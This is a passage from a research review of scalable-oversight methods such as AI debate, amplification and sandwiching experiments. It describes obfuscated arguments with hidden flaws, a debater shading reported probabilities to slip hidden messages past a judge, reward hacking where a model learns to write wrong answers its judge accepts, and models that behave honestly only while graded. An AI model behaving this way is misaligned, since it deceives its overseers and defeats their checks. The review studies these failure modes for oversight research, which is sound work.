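In the prime-counting debate, Bob won because he knew which half of the range was wrong. Suppose instead that Alice gives an argument of 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and one of them is false. Bob has other grounds for knowing that her conclusion is wrong, but neither of them can tell where the mistake is. He has to pick a step at random, so in 999 out of 1,000 such debates the judge checks a correct step and Alice wins. The judge would need about 700 debates for an even chance of seeing the flaw, which is not much less work than reading all 1,000 steps.

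In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this happens in practice. They ran debates on physics questions, with people as debaters and judges, and found ways to stop several dishonest tricks. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it meant. To prevent this, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know what had been said since. But they found no way to stop long arguments with a hidden flaw, which they call obfuscated arguments.

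In their recipe for one, the liar picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the false answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The liar argues that it is true and that it supports the answer, then repeats this with other sub-claims. With ten independent sub-claims, the chance that all of them are true is 1 in 1,024. The argument therefore almost certainly rests on at least one false premise, but neither the liar nor anyone else knows which.

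One of Barnes and Christiano's examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Quick tests show that it is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. A liar can claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Bob, the honest debater, knows that one of these statements is false, but to say which, he would have to do much of the work of finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for long, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to find one is little evidence that none exists. But in the physics debates, they saw nothing that exposed the dishonest arguments.

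The judge cannot reject a long argument just because the opponent insists it contains an error somewhere, since a liar can say the same about a correct argument. Honest arguments are often long too. One in the experiments already had around 30 claims with less than half of it written out. Checking a random step hardly helps the judge tell a correct 1,000-step argument from an obfuscated one, because the step will always be right in the correct argument and will be right 99.9% of the time in the obfuscated one.

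Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would have found any flaw in it. The argument therefore has to be fairly short, or so robust that its conclusion would hold unless many of its steps were wrong. When the debaters have limited computing power, the class of questions a judge can settle shrinks from PSPACE to the much smaller MA, which is roughly the questions for which someone can write out a complete proof of manageable length. Many experts know more than they can prove in this way. A physicist who has seen hundreds of similar problems may have good reason to be 90% sure of an answer, yet be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. The same is probably true of experienced alignment researchers.

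### Rules for debaters with limited computing power

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument. The paper assumes that she can break her reasoning into steps that a person could check, even if nobody has time to check them all. Bob can go through all of any argument short enough for Alice to write. He points to a faulty step, and the judge looks only at that step.

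They prove that an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and that the number of human judgements needed stays the same however long the argument is. Their example is an AI system that drafts contracts, in which a misplaced comma has sometimes cost millions. A person would need to read only a few sentences of each contract, whatever its length. They checked one of their main theorems with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

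The theorems do not cover a debater that knows the right answer but cannot write out the reasons. Even if it can, the full explanation may be far longer than the reasoning it used. Similarly, a programmer under these rules would have to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) examines the related problem of whether a single AI system can prove its work to a judge without an opponent when the work depends on human judgement.

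*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), written two years later by most of the same researchers, proposes rules that keep the short path. Alice again splits her claim into sub-claims, but Bob only has to give each one a probability of being true, rather than find the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. A person judges the last claim. Alice earns a reward only if she correctly predicted whether Bob's probability was too high or too low, and the size of the reward depends on how large his error was.

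Suppose for simplicity that Alice presents all 1,000 steps of the earlier argument at once. Bob doesn't know where the flaw is, so he gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right and says that the conclusion is false. Alice can gain much only by choosing the flawed step, where 99.9% is badly wrong, but she can't find it either. At any other step Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, so she gains almost nothing. She therefore loses when nobody can find the flaw, whereas under the original rules she won.

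Bob can use the same tactic against an honest argument. If a true conclusion needs all 1,000 steps, he can doubt each one very slightly and reject the whole, and Alice cannot show that any one of his probabilities is far off. So the guarantee for an honest Alice covers only stable arguments. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρε of changing. When 1,000 steps must all hold, ρ is 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that claim, so ρ is only 4.

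Alice must also be able to answer all her own sub-claims correctly. If she can, and her argument is stable, she is guaranteed a positive average score against any Bob. A dishonest Alice does worse on average, even when her argument is unstable, if Bob has somewhat more computing power than she does. If training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. The rules are cautious, because fragile arguments lose even when they are true.

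The result holds only on average, so a judge can still reach the wrong verdict on a particular question. The guaranteed limit on Bob's computing grows very fast with the number of sub-claims in each split, by a factor of 64 for two sub-claims and more than a billion for ten. A long argument therefore has to go through many small splits. The proof that a good Bob exists relies on a training procedure that nobody could run, because it needs the correct answers at every step. The paper's first version had an error in the main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of its authors found the error and corrected it in a revision of July 2026.

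Nobody knows how many important arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that findings built on many separate pieces of evidence may be stable, but that mathematical proofs are not. They suggest that debaters could hand proofs to a program such as Lean. They leave open what happens when human judgement is systematically wrong. If Alice, Bob and the judge all make the same false assumption, nothing in the rules would expose it.

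*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for the same stable arguments, with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her conclusion would flip if just a few sub-claims were wrong, which wins him the debate, or pick one sub-claim and continue from there.

Suppose Alice has to show that a majority of 99 papers support some claim, and she says that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the claim, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a random pick will hit one of them about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would leave her without a majority, so Bob can object to the narrow margin and win even if she is right.

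With several levels of sub-claims, the chance of catching a lie shrinks at each level. If there are five levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance at each, he will catch Alice about once in 1,024 debates. Running that many debates is far more work than following one path with a Bob who knows where to look, but far less than checking the full tree, which would have about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. Under these rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, on every question and not just on average.

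Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules can do much better if they use the judge only as a black box, asking for her answers without knowing how she reaches them. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would have to learn something about human judgement and build it into the rules. They would also have to show that training finds the winning strategies that these theorems prove exist. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for putting learning at the centre of the theory.

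### An honest winner can still mislead

These results all concern whether the judge reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, ask what other beliefs the judge might form during the debate. In their example, Alice correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but she chooses evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance is the cause. She says nothing false and deserves to win, but the judge also forms a view about the cause, which nobody debated.

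In one version of doubly-efficient debate, human judgement is partly random. Alice reports a probability for each step of the reasoning. Bob can challenge any report, and the judge settles the challenge by sampling human judgements. Sampling doesn't give an exact probability, so the judge has to allow a margin of error. Alice can shift every report slightly in one direction without exceeding this margin, and her choice of direction can carry a message.

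Holland and colleagues prove that small enough shading hardly affects Alice's chance of winning against an honest Bob. The information she conveys grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shading, until she has conveyed the whole message. They assume that no step is nearly certain either way. In the most favourable case their proof allows, Alice can shade each probability by up to 1/2,400, so she would need a debate of several million steps to convey much. With the same constants, the judge would need some 20 million samples of human judgement to settle a single challenge. Such a debate would be impractical, so the result is useful mainly for showing how these quantities grow.

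Their partial remedy is to let Bob challenge Alice's average error over many recent steps. Averaging cancels out most of the random error but leaves steady shading in place. With their constants, the window must be longer than 256 steps to catch any shading that the single-step check misses. An honest Alice with a true claim then wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shades enough for the window to detect wins less than 1% of the time. This check adds to the judge's work, and the proof covers only steady shading in one direction. Alice may have other ways to choose among true statements, as she did with the bridge.

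### How debate relates to amplification

In theory, debate and amplification can answer about the same range of questions. Complexity theorists can define the complexity class PSPACE either by games with a manageable number of moves or by questions that split into sub-questions through a manageable number of levels. Debate corresponds to the first definition and amplification to the second. Both methods also need a person who can answer the smallest questions correctly.

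The main practical difference between debate and amplification is who decides what to examine. In another travel example, which Barnes gave on the podcast AXRP (2021), two models each propose a destination and criticise the other's, whereas in amplification a person hands out parts of the planning. With 1,000 possible destinations and a judge who can only compare two at a time, amplification needs a knockout tournament with ten rounds. A debate can end after two statements, because the second model will name a better place if there is one.

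This helps when good sub-questions are hard to think of. In the laboratory's safety review, Bob has a reason to search for the assumption the experiments share, and H can judge whether he is right once he points it out. Irving and colleagues suggest giving amplification the same advantage by training the system that asks the sub-questions to expose contradictions in the answers.

Amplification has its own version of obfuscation. H may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and the tree can then produce a wrong conclusion even though each reply looks reasonable. Barnes and Christiano think the problem may limit both debate and amplification.

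### A training signal or a briefing

Suppose Alice and Bob have finished a debate about the laboratory's new training method, which Alice argued is safe. Bob said that all the experiments in its favour rely on one assumption. Alice named an experiment that she said doesn't rely on it, and Bob explained why it does.

Developers who are building a candidate safe AI use the judge's verdict as a training reward and may never look at the debate again. In the original proposal, the trained model no longer needs to debate and just states its answer. In doubly-efficient debate, the two systems keep debating after training, but without a human judge, and users trust Alice's answer unless Bob finds a flaw. In both cases, people rely on how training changed the model, which is the subject of the safety case that some researchers have built on debate.

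A researcher can instead read the exchange as a briefing before she decides about the method. She can look up the experiment that Alice named, ask Bob a question, or conclude that both missed the point. Bob is useful to her if he raises a sound objection that she would not have thought of, even without a proof that training reached an equilibrium.

In other ways a briefing has to be better than a training signal. If a lie is exposed in one debate out of 1,000, the liar's average reward still falls a little, and over a very long training run that might be enough to discourage the lie. A researcher reading a single transcript would almost certainly miss it. Even with the rules of Li and colleagues, which protect every individual question, she might have to run hundreds of debates to benefit from the guarantee.

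The transcript also follows only one line of argument. That is enough for a verdict if both sides play well, but a reader who has to understand the method will also want to know which objections Bob considered and dropped. If Alice's choice of evidence gives the reader a mistaken idea of why the experiments succeeded, the reader may remember it along with the verdict and rely on it in the next decision, when Bob isn't there to challenge it.

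## Tests of whether people judge better with help

The theorems about debate assume a judge who can settle the last small disagreement correctly. Real judges get tired, misread things and start with opinions, so researchers have to test whether AI help leads judges to more accurate conclusions. Both uses of amplification depend on that improvement. It is the only purpose of a reasoning aid, and an AI meant to be safe that learns from an assisted overseer will also learn her mistakes.

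### Sandwiching and the three baselines

Experimenters can tell whether a judge was right only if they know the answer, which seems to rule out tests on the questions that matter most. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 proposal, sandwiching, addresses this problem by using a task on which an AI model knows more than ordinary people but less than experts. The ordinary participants must get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or their writing. Experts take part only at the end, when they mark the results.

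In the full research programme that Bowman and colleagues describe, participants would adjust their method until they were convinced that the model's work was sound, and then the experts would reveal whether they were right. Researchers would improve the method and repeat the exercise, hoping to find one that works at the first attempt without expert correction. Such a method might still work on questions whose answers no expert can check. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same roles in software development. A user with little knowledge of the field works with a model on a document, and an expert who took no part judges how well the result matches what the user wanted.

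Most experiments are simpler. They use multiple-choice questions with an answer key and compare the scores of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Comparing the joint score with each solo score shows whether the AI helped the person and whether the person added anything to the AI's answers. If people improve from 55% to 70% with help from an AI that scores 80% by itself, they would have scored higher by copying its answers.

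### Splitting an argument among strangers

The non-profit Ought tested decomposition using people in place of AI assistants. Some of its goals were very hard, such as having people solve difficult textbook exercises when each had little time and had not read the book. Its supporters did not expect a small group to succeed without further techniques, such as software to do some of the decomposition. The poor results of the relay work that Wentworth cites are therefore weak evidence about much larger decomposition trees.

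By October 2019, Ought had more than 60 participants working over 150 hours a week in total. It had also switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the checking of an expert's work. In the experiment Ought (2020) reported, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then argued for the claim, true or not, with sub-claims and short quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

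Each judge saw only one step. Some decided whether the sub-claims, if true, would support the main claim, and others decided whether the quotations supported one sub-claim. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step of the argument for it.

Across 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements, accuracy was 55% when judges saw only the claim, 65% when they also saw quotations, and 69% when the argument included sub-claims as well. Rejecting every claim would have given 51% accuracy, since 25 of the 49 were false. At its best, the method accepted one false claim but rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

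Even these modest figures overstate how well the method works. Several judges assessed each step, and the researchers chose the rule for combining their answers after seeing the data. Under two other rules they tried, the arguments with sub-claims scored 59% and 55%. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps and tended to believe what they read, including most of the false claims.

They were also bad at noticing that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations described the characters as "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which sounds like teenagers. The full review made clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate, but the opposing expert could find no short quotation that showed this. The model that mistook a dance for a marriage proposal had the same difficulty.

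Ought ended these experiments in late 2019 and turned to building Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. The results are discouraging for proposals to build a safe AI by decomposition, because such an AI would need trees far deeper than two levels. They matter less for a reasoning aid, because a researcher can look at all the steps of a split-up argument together and go back to the review.

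### Questioning the model directly

Bowman and colleagues ran the first sandwiching experiment, using only conversation. Participants questioned a chat model with 52 billion parameters in any way they liked. Some answered exam questions from MMLU, which ranges from high-school to professional level. Others answered questions about a 5,000-word story from the QuALITY collection, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read the story.

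On the exam questions, people scored 57% alone, the model alone scored at most 66%, and the two together scored 75%. On the stories, the scores were 49%, 67% and 77%. Published estimates for experts are 90% and 93.5%, so working with the model closed more than half of the gap between unaided participants and experts. Participants learned to ask for facts and definitions before asking the full question. They also put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, to check whether its answers were consistent.

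The experiment was small and somewhat favourable to the pairs. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group who did better alone than the model (84% and 89%). Participants saw the right answer after every question, which told them whether their tactics were working. An overseer of a superhuman system would not get that feedback. Participants also became overconfident. On the exam questions, the group's most confident answers, given with 99% certainty, were right 81% of the time.

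Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may have come from participants answering when they knew the answer and otherwise believing the model. This strategy requires no skill at spotting the model's mistakes, and it will stop helping once models know nearly everything their users know.

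Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that ordinary people would know very little about, in contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 participants answered four two-option questions, and the model's own answer was right for exactly three of them. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, below the model's 75%.

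Some simple algebra shows how hard it is to beat a good model. Suppose the AI is right with probability a. The person overrules it with probability w when it is wrong and with probability r when it is right. On questions with two options, the pair does better than the AI alone only if

(1 − a) × w > a × r, which is the same as w/r > a/(1 − a).

To do at least as well as an AI that is right 75% of the time, a person must be at least three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Recchia and colleagues' participants overruled the model on 72 of the 192 questions it got wrong, or 38%. Their overall score implies that they also overruled it on about 100 of the 576 it got right, or roughly 18%, so they were only about twice as likely to overrule a wrong answer. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would have to be at least 19 times as likely.

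Accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it may be the wrong measure for safety. Suppose each of the model's answers had been an assurance that some training method was safe. The participants would have stopped 72 unsafe methods and let 120 through, and they would also have stopped about 100 safe ones. A laboratory that always believed the model would have stopped no methods at all. Using the participants' judgement would be better than believing the model if releasing an unsafe method was more than about 1.4 times as bad as holding back a safe one, which is easy to believe.

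Not all of the 72 successes came from good judgement either. In 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the researchers the wrong one beforehand. In 40, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. A model with a consistent but false account would not reveal its errors this way.

More time did not help in a follow-up study. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. GPT-4 also gave half of them a list of things to look up. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful.

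Participants were more confident in the model's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong. They seem to have counted any confirmed detail as support for the conclusion. Ten other people did the same work without AI and scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%.

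These results fit a wider pattern. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in which people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than both where people alone were better than the AI, and worse than the AI where the AI alone was better. The overall disadvantage did not appear in the studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may not be permanent. But builders of a reasoning aid for alignment can't assume that a clever researcher working with a clever model will do better than either alone.

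### When the judge cannot see the evidence

Debate did not help judges in the first tests that used written arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with these arguments than without them. The same group added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), and the judges' accuracy was again about the same with or without the arguments.

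Later experiments on similar questions favoured debate, partly because they compared it with a different baseline. Michael and colleagues (2023) used consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. A judge who always trusts the adviser will score 50%, so consultancy is much easier to beat than an honest attempt to answer. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters were skilled people, but not when they were copies of GPT-4.

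Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy. But according to Recchia and colleagues, judges with a single adviser agreed more often with a stronger one, so they were wrong more often when it argued for the wrong answer. Persuasive skill seems to help a judge only if someone equally skilled is arguing the other side.

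In these experiments, the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the benefit therefore came from the debaters finding the relevant sentences, which a good search tool could also do.

That is still useful in a reasoning aid. A researcher with thousands of pages of experimental logs may have time to read only ten, and two debaters competing to show her the most damaging page could save her weeks. The finding is weaker evidence for debate as a design for safe AI, because a judge who rewards answers on the hardest questions will often have all the evidence and still not know what follows from it.

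### When the judge has the evidence but not the skill

Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on many tasks, including mathematics and coding, with weak language models as judges. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. They also tested open consultancy, a fairer form of consultancy in which the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. According to Recchia and colleagues, debate had no consistent advantage over open consultancy in overall accuracy. It helped when the stronger model was wrong and hurt when the stronger model was right.

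Elasky and colleagues looked for a rule that predicts when an opponent helps a judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. The same model, acting as a critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model, the judge, saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also decided without the critic's arguments.

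The experiment used five debater-judge pairs. The score, out of 100, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and incorrect ones.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change when a critic takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
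| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the critic's claims. If the critic said a program would fail on a particular input, the judge worked through that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked far less than it did without a critic. It reported the disagreement as though it were evidence in itself.

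Judges in the successful pairs improved mostly by rejecting more bad solutions. They accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique was enough, since later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, though, and with only five pairs Elasky and colleagues can't distinguish that simpler explanation from their own.

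The finding about single critiques agrees with earlier OpenAI studies from 2022 and 2024, cited by Elasky and colleagues, in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code. The critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were also harder to criticise, so it is not obvious which effect will be stronger as models grow.

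This suggests two checks before anyone relies on a critic as a reasoning aid. Its builders can measure whether it spots errors better than the intended readers do, and whether those readers check what it says. A senior alignment researcher may know more about her subject than the critic does, in which case she gains little. A junior researcher may gain more, but only if she doesn't accept the critic's objections without checking them. Training a candidate safe AI requires that fewer wrong solutions earn a reward. But programs and puzzles have answers that a computer can check, and nobody has shown that the same gain appears on questions about safety.

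### Judges who start out wrong

People usually already have an opinion on an important question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged whether claims about it were true. Debate raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%, by about the same amount in both groups. When a single adviser argued against what a judge believed, accuracy fell from 63% to 59%. It fell most among judges with mainstream views, from 66% to 53%, and they changed their minds readily, often in the wrong direction.

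The most recent large experiment is by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. They also arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Someone who believes this will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when it actually restricted an existing market. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each.

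Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is close to what a judge would score by believing everything the adviser said.

The gain from debate is weaker evidence than it looks. The judges in that group, about 90 people, began below 50%, so a debate that confused them into guessing would also have raised their score. A group of that size guessing at random would score 57.6% or higher about one time in eleven. A separate group, who read debates before discussing them with other people, provides better evidence. Their score rose from 52% to 63% before any discussion began, which is hard to explain by guessing, but the gain was not statistically significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests they had run.

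The discussion itself added nothing, and combining the judges' separate answers by vote worked better. When votes were weighted by the judges' confidence, accuracy rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Individual judges' confidence was also informative. Across the two groups, 61% of answers after the debate were right, compared with 75% of those that judges held with at least 85% confidence. A laboratory could act only on confident verdicts and give the rest more scrutiny, though in the experiment that meant setting aside nearly three-quarters of the answers.

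Carro and colleagues also asked language models to judge the same debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Voting among three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant improvement, as one would expect if copies share their errors. When the copies discussed their answers, outnumbered copies switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong (26% against 18% in panels of three). In panels made up of different models, outnumbered models switched more often when they were wrong.

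These figures also allow a comparison with an AI alone, which the human part of the experiment lacks. The five commercial models answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly before reading any debate, while the people answered 58% correctly after reading arguments from a stronger model.

| Experiment | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
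| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Recchia and colleagues, conversation | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Recchia and colleagues, online research | 73% | 75% | 74% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41% | 85–93% | 58% |

The last row is a little unfair to people, because Carro and colleagues made sure many of them began with a false belief. When they put a false belief into Claude Sonnet 4's instructions, it scored 13% before the debate and 8% after, far worse than any group of people. Still, the best way for a person to get these questions right would have been to ask a model and accept its answer.

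That is a serious problem for the usual case for debate with human judges. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who simply heard a leading model's preferred answer and its reasons. The experiment by Carro and colleagues is not such a test, because their adviser argued for an assigned answer. A fair test would need questions that the model often gets wrong in ways a person could recognise. Unsolved questions in alignment may well be like this, but they have no answer key against which to score people's judgements.

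Such a test has to show different things for the two uses. Someone who builds a reasoning aid could accept that the model knows more than its user about supersonic aircraft, and ask whether debate helps the user on questions where the model is unreliable. Recchia and colleagues found a hint that it does. Participants who read arguments for both options before talking to the model did better than the others when the model was wrong, though not overall. Developers of a candidate safe AI need the judge to be right often enough, and without consistent bias, across all the training data, because the model will learn whatever the judge rewards.

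### Training a model to convince its judge

Most experiments so far have used an AI that was not trained to persuade its judge. Training changes the problem because a model trained on human approval can learn to give answers that are convincing but wrong, as Wen and colleagues showed in 2024.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, produced the same effect with an AI judge and measured it closely. A model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style mathematics problems, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each solution was correct. For correctness, the reward depended only on the judge's votes. The researchers had the right answers but used them only for monitoring.

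The model improved at first. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The judge itself did not change, but it got steadily worse at telling this model's right answers from its wrong ones.

In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who read each of Alice's solutions and wrote a critique before the judge voted. Bob got the share of the votes that Alice lost. With Bob, the judge stayed about as reliable as at the start, and accuracy held near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model from the answer key. The judge scored only 66.7% when it tried the problems itself, so it was supervising a model clearly better than itself.

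Two percentage points is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues think the stability matters more. Without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. When the researchers made the judge even weaker, the model learned to fool it sooner, but adding a turn in which Alice answered Bob made up for this. Debate also did better when the researchers gave the model instructions that pushed it towards misaligned behaviour.

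This is some of the best evidence that debate could help to train a candidate safe AI, but it depended on a word limit. Without one, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, and he soon won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless designers restrict them in some way. In similar work by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy rose but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the set-ups differed, because Wells and colleagues' model had largely mastered its easier problems before training began.

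The judge in these experiments was also a machine, and it only had to decide whether a final answer was correct. A human judge has different weaknesses, and training would teach a model to exploit those instead. In a safety assessment, the judge has to assess the reasoning as well, and there is no answer key to show whether the judge has become unreliable.

A reasoning aid can have this problem even if its builders don't train it on its users' decisions. Many language models have already learned from human ratings, so the model behind an aid may have had a lot of training in sounding right to people. Adding a critic may help, but the 150-word limit that worked in training is a poor fit for this use. A researcher may need far more than that to understand a subtle flaw in a safety argument, but Bob learned to beat correct solutions as well as wrong ones when allowed to write at length.

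## What an amplified system needs in order to be safe itself

If a judge with AI help always reached the right verdict, the AI would have succeeded as a reasoning aid. Developers trying to show that the AI itself is safe would still lack most of their argument, because correct verdicts only show how the model behaved on the questions they asked it in training. A model could earn full marks in training by writing honest safety assessments while people grade them, then write dishonest ones once it guards the laboratory's computers.

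Hubinger's four tests (outer alignment, inner alignment, training competitiveness and performance competitiveness) help show what else the developers need. He applied them to debate and several versions of amplification, but cautioned that the inventors of these methods might describe their methods differently.

### Amplification on the four tests

In the loop that Hubinger calls "imitative amplification", a model learns to copy the team's answers. A model that copied them perfectly would end up as HCH, the endless tree of people consulting one another. The method is therefore outer aligned if people would be happy with HCH's answers. Hubinger sees some reason for hope because the tree contains only people, and developers can choose those people and tell them how to work.

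Developers could instead reward the model for answers that H approves of. This might produce a more capable system, because people can often recognise a good idea they would never have had. But the tree would then contain models as well as people. Each model would be trained to win the approval of the person below it, who would rely on another such model. Hubinger thinks it would be quite difficult to guarantee anything about this tree. An idea that sounds compelling when H approves it can turn out much later to be worthless.

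Inner alignment is harder. Only an unlimited model trained on unlimited data would match HCH exactly, so any real model is an approximation and may have picked up goals of its own during training. Hubinger proposes that before each new model takes over, H and her current assistants examine it for signs of deception, using transparency tools that show what goes on inside a neural network.

The inspectors are at least as strong as the team that the model learned to copy. The model may be stronger still, because it may find better ways of thinking as it learns to compress the team's slow work into a fast answer. A model that becomes deceptive between inspections may also have learned to hide its deception by the next one.

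Hubinger therefore suggests looking for myopia, which may be easier to verify than honesty. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences, so it has no reason to mislead H today to gain power next year. Developers could also make the inspectors' findings part of the training reward. That would discourage deception from the start, but it might also teach the model to pass inspections.

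Hubinger is cautiously positive about the method's competitiveness. He expects that copying human language will be an efficient way to learn general decision-making, though not fine motor control. The method would become too expensive if new models hardly ever passed inspection. Whether people would want the finished system depends on what HCH can do. If some problems need a flash of insight that no tree of people can reproduce, a system that copies the tree won't solve them. This is close to Wentworth's objection that the hardest problems can't be broken into subproblems.

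### Debate on the four tests

In Hubinger's version of debate, Alice and Bob can use transparency tools on each other, and either can win by showing the judge evidence that the other is deceptive.

Outer alignment depends on whether users get honest and helpful advice. Alice will defend whichever position gives her the best chance of winning, so they get such advice only if it wins most often. Hubinger treats whether it does as an open question. He worries, among other things, that a position with many parts may be hard to defend even when it is true.

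Bob complicates inner alignment because he has to defend the second most likely answer, which means arguing for things he doesn't believe. Developers need a rule that allows this but forbids other deception. Some newer set-ups avoid the problem. For example, the critic that Elasky and colleagues used could agree with a solution. It is also unclear how debaters would learn to catch deception. They need examples to practise on, and developers might have to create deceptive models to provide them.

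Programs mastered Go and StarCraft partly by playing against themselves, which suggests that debate could be an efficient way to train. But those games don't need a person to decide who won. Developers could train a model to predict the judge's verdicts, though they would then have to trust that model too. Even with an AI judge, Kenton and colleagues found that adding a second player made debate take longer to reach its peak accuracy. To keep the game stable, they cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each training adjustment, to a quarter, and only half of each batch went into improving Alice's solutions.

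The theoretical results on performance are encouraging. If debaters with unlimited computing power can cross-examine each other, they can convince a limited judge of the answer to any question in NEXP, a class that computer scientists believe is larger than PSPACE. Hubinger adds that the practical benefit may be very small, because real debaters have limited computing power.

### The induction argument

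Christiano's argument that amplification preserves good intentions has the form of a mathematical induction. It needs three claims:

1. The first model is well-meaning, in the sense that it tries to do what H wants, even if it makes mistakes.
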